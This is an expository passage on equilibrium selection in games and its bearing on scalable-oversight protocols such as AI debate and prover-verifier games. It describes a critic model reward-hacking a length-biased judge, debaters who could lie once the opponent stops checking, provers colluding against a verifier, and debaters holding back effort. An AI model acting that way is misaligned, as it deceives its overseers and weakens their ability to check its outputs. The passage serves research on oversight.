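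A designer also cannot always remove a plausible bad equilibrium by changing the rules. *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026) gives an example with a principal and workers in which a mechanism achieves the principal's goal whatever the players know about each other, but any such mechanism also has an equilibrium that produces the best outcome for the workers instead. The paper credits the general result to Repullo (1985).

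### Six selection rules side by side

The table applies six of the selection rules from earlier sections to the two running examples.

| Selection rule | Stag hunt | Battle of the sexes |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff dominance | both Stag (4, 4) | selects nothing |
| Risk dominance | both Hare (3, 3) | tie between both A and both B |
| Pareto-optimal oracle | both Stag (4, 4) | both A (2, 1) or both B (1, 2) |
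| Rare mistakes, equally likely everywhere | both Hare (3, 3) | half the time both A, half the time both B |
| Egalitarian correlated device | both Stag (4, 4) | fair coin between both A and both B (3/2, 3/2) |
| Each agent picks its favourite equilibrium | both Stag (4, 4) | A against B (0, 0) |

The entry for rare mistakes in the battle of the sexes assumes that two equally large populations play the two roles. Harsanyi and Selten's full theory breaks the tie in risk dominance by choosing the mixed equilibrium.

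Four of the six rules select Stag, but all four judge an equilibrium by what the players get when everybody plays their part, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. The other two, risk dominance and rare mistakes, give weight to what happens when a partner doesn't, and both select Hare. The choice between Stag and Hare therefore depends on which way of judging an equilibrium one adopts, not on how many rules select each.

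In the battle of the sexes, even whether the players match depends on the selection rule. They match under the device and the Pareto-optimal oracle, and almost always when mistakes are rare, but not if each agent picks its own favourite equilibrium.

In every row of the stag hunt column, both hunters use the same rule and each gets at least 3. If one instead follows payoff dominance and the other risk dominance, the first gets 0. So a claim that is true in every equilibrium can be false when the agents fail to reach one.

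### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two systems argue about a question, a human judge picks the winner, and each system maximizes its own chance of winning. The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this holds, both debaters will try to tell the truth in *all* Nash equilibria, the second of the three claims.

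We can more reasonably hope that a result survives a change of equilibrium in debate than in the stag hunt. Debate is a zero-sum game, so its equilibria all have the same value and are interchangeable. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives a guarantee that if a claim is true, the debater defending it has a strategy that wins with at least a certain probability whatever the opponent does. This debater must do at least as well in every equilibrium, so the guarantee doesn't depend on which one is played.

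Even when a game has a unique value, whether the winning answer is true depends on the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a single Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and criticize the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost all problems, because the judge favoured length. With a limit, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer than in training without a critic. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the limit, 72.6 per cent without a critic, and 77.3 per cent when the model trained on the correct answers. The players' rewards from the judge added up to a constant with or without the limit, so the improvement came from changing the game, not from selecting a different equilibrium.

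Recent protocols also differ in which equilibria they cover. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) call a protocol successful if the first debater answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium. Their theorem covers every approximate equilibrium in which the first debater commits to a strategy before the second, given some assumptions about the questions and arguments. The order matters in their proof because they construct the second debater's strategy from the first's, using only somewhat more computation. In a finite zero-sum game where players can commit to any mixed strategy, the order makes no difference.

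*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes this condition. The first debater, Alice, gives an answer and divides her argument into subclaims. The second, Bob, wins at once if the argument is too sensitive to errors in a few subclaims. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random and they repeat the process on it, until they reach one that a human can check.

Suppose a claim is true if more than half of the relevant papers support it, and Alice, one of two debaters, says two thirds do. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, so checking one of the papers she cites at random exposes her with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. With three levels of such arguments, the chance of catching a false answer is at least 1/64 in one debate and 99 per cent over 293 debates. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is a *dominant strategy*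 for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other does, so neither needs to predict which equilibrium the other will play.

Even then, some strategies do equally well. An honest Alice wins whatever Bob does, so Bob loses nothing if he stops checking her arguments. Once he stops, Alice can win either by lying or by being honest. It is not an equilibrium for Alice to lie while Bob doesn't check, because Bob could win by checking again, but training might still pass through this state. Irving and colleagues worry about a cycle like this, in which both debaters become honest and forget how to point out lies, and then one of them wins for a while by lying.

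*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows how much ties can matter while debaters are still learning what convinces the judge. In its example, every round repeats the same question, whose true answer is 0 or 1. A proposer chooses an answer and one of two arguments. The judge reaches the true answer whatever the responder says if the proposer uses the strong argument, but accepts whichever answer the responder names if the proposer uses the weak one. The proposer starts with a random combination of answer and argument and changes it only after losing.

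In the worst case for the responder, the proposer is right and uses the strong argument every time. Every responder strategy then loses every round, so all of them are equally good by a worst-case standard. But they have very different effects on learning:

- If the responder always repeats the proposer's answer, a wrong answer with the weak argument is never exposed. The proposer starts with this combination a quarter of the time, so the expected number of wrong answers in *T* rounds is at least *T*/4.
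- If the responder always names the opposite answer, the expected number of wrong answers is at most 1.5, however many rounds there are.

Lechner and colleagues exclude the first strategy by counting only losses the responder could have avoided. In another of their examples, debaters who minimize avoidable losses can still be wrong in half the rounds, but debaters who cooperate with each other make at most one mistake.

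A developer who relies on debate therefore has to show that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium and that the system rarely makes mistakes in such equilibria. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) list these as separate claims in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. The theorems of Brown-Cohen and Li and their colleagues support the second claim. The first requires that the debaters haven't held back from strategies that would earn more reward, and Buhl and colleagues say there is currently no robust way to establish this.

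### Prover-verifier games

A *prover-verifier game* has one untrusted prover and a weaker but trusted verifier. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a version in which the verifier wants to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover wants the verifier to answer yes whatever the truth is. In a good protocol, the prover can convince the verifier whenever the answer is yes, and no prover can convince it when the answer is no. The game isn't zero-sum, because both players gain from a correct yes.

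Anil and colleagues compare eight versions, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and in when the players see the question. The table groups them by result.

| Order of moves | Is every good protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium a good protocol? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, before seeing the question | yes | yes | nothing |
| Both at once, before seeing the question | yes | no | the verifier ignores the prover |
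| Prover first, then verifier, both before seeing the question | no | no | the prover reveals nothing |
| Any order in which the verifier has seen the question | no | no | the verifier just gives the right answer, without a test |

If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, the prover may send the same message every time while the verifier ignores it. When half the correct answers are yes, this verifier does no better than a coin toss. This is still an equilibrium, because the verifier can't learn anything from a constant message and the prover can't influence a verifier that ignores its messages.

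A verifier that moves first can avoid this outcome by committing to a test. In one task, the verifier has to say whether an image contains a blue plus sign. It can commit to answering yes only if there is one at the coordinates the prover gives, and the prover's best response is to give the right coordinates whenever it can. If the prover commits first, the verifier can use any information in the messages to detect when the answer is no, so the prover does best to send no information.

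*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) shows that the result depends on Anil and colleagues' restrictions on the players' strategies. Without these restrictions, having the verifier move first doesn't guarantee that every equilibrium is a good protocol or that every good protocol is an equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day restore both guarantees, for approximate equilibria, by allowing several rounds of messages and scoring the players on their worst case instead of their average. Their definition also has the leader expect the followers to play whichever equilibrium is worst for the leader, so it doesn't assume that ties break in the leader's favour.

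*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) applied the idea to language models that solve school mathematics problems. Its theorem also covers equilibria in which the verifier moves first, but the researchers trained the verifier and the prover in turn, which does not guarantee finding such an equilibrium. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. Over successive rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool, and people with limited time became better at judging solutions from a prover trained to be helpful.

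In the introduction to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) write that the prover's outputs are checkable "at equilibrium", but they omit the condition that the verifier moves first. That condition separates good equilibria from bad ones in Anil and colleagues' game. Kim and Lee's own theorem, for a variant in which one model rewrites another's solutions in a checkable form, covers only equilibria that meet it. In their tests, the rewritten solution kept the original answer 99.8 per cent of the time. This supports the claim that the rewriting is faithful, but not the claim that the verifier rejects every false solution.

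### Can agents settle the choice themselves?

A modeller who leaves out equilibrium selection because real agents have other ways to agree needs evidence that those ways work in the case at hand. Agents can communicate, they may share their training, or their designers can give them a convention. Each of these can fail, though there is good evidence that such things help. Messages greatly increased stag hunting among Charness's students, and copies of one language model name the same city or colour far more often than two people do.

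Communication can also have good and bad equilibria. *Adversarial Elicitation* (2026) studies mechanisms for obtaining information. If the principal fully commits to how it will use the answers, a mechanism that is optimal in its best equilibrium also has a "babbling" equilibrium, which is no better for the principal than having no information. Communication can also help the agents that a protocol is meant to check. In one of Hammond and Adam-Day's protocols, the verifier questions two provers separately, but the provers can agree on a joint strategy beforehand, so the protocol has to withstand every such agreement as well as strategies chosen independently.

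Researchers could test whether communication leads agents to choose the same equilibrium by running the same agents with and without messages. If it does, the agents should reach the same equilibrium more often with messages, including when they prefer different ones, and they should do what they announced.

The natural test for shared training is cross-play between agents trained separately, if possible by different developers. If they coordinate as well as agents that trained together, the training method produces the common choice. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, one model plays both solver and critic, so a similar test would pair its critic with a solver from another training run. The judge should remain just as reliable if the benefit of debate comes from the rules of the game, but not if it comes from habits the two roles share.

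A convention should still work when researchers change details it isn't supposed to depend on, such as the order of the options or the language of the instructions. The designers also have to be willing to adopt it, which is doubtful when they prefer different equilibria.

Whichever method the agents use, the best evidence would come from predicting the equilibrium in advance and having the prediction hold for agents as varied as those that will meet in practice. Researchers would also need to vary the starting point, because learners that always start well inside Stag's basin of attraction will reach Stag every time.
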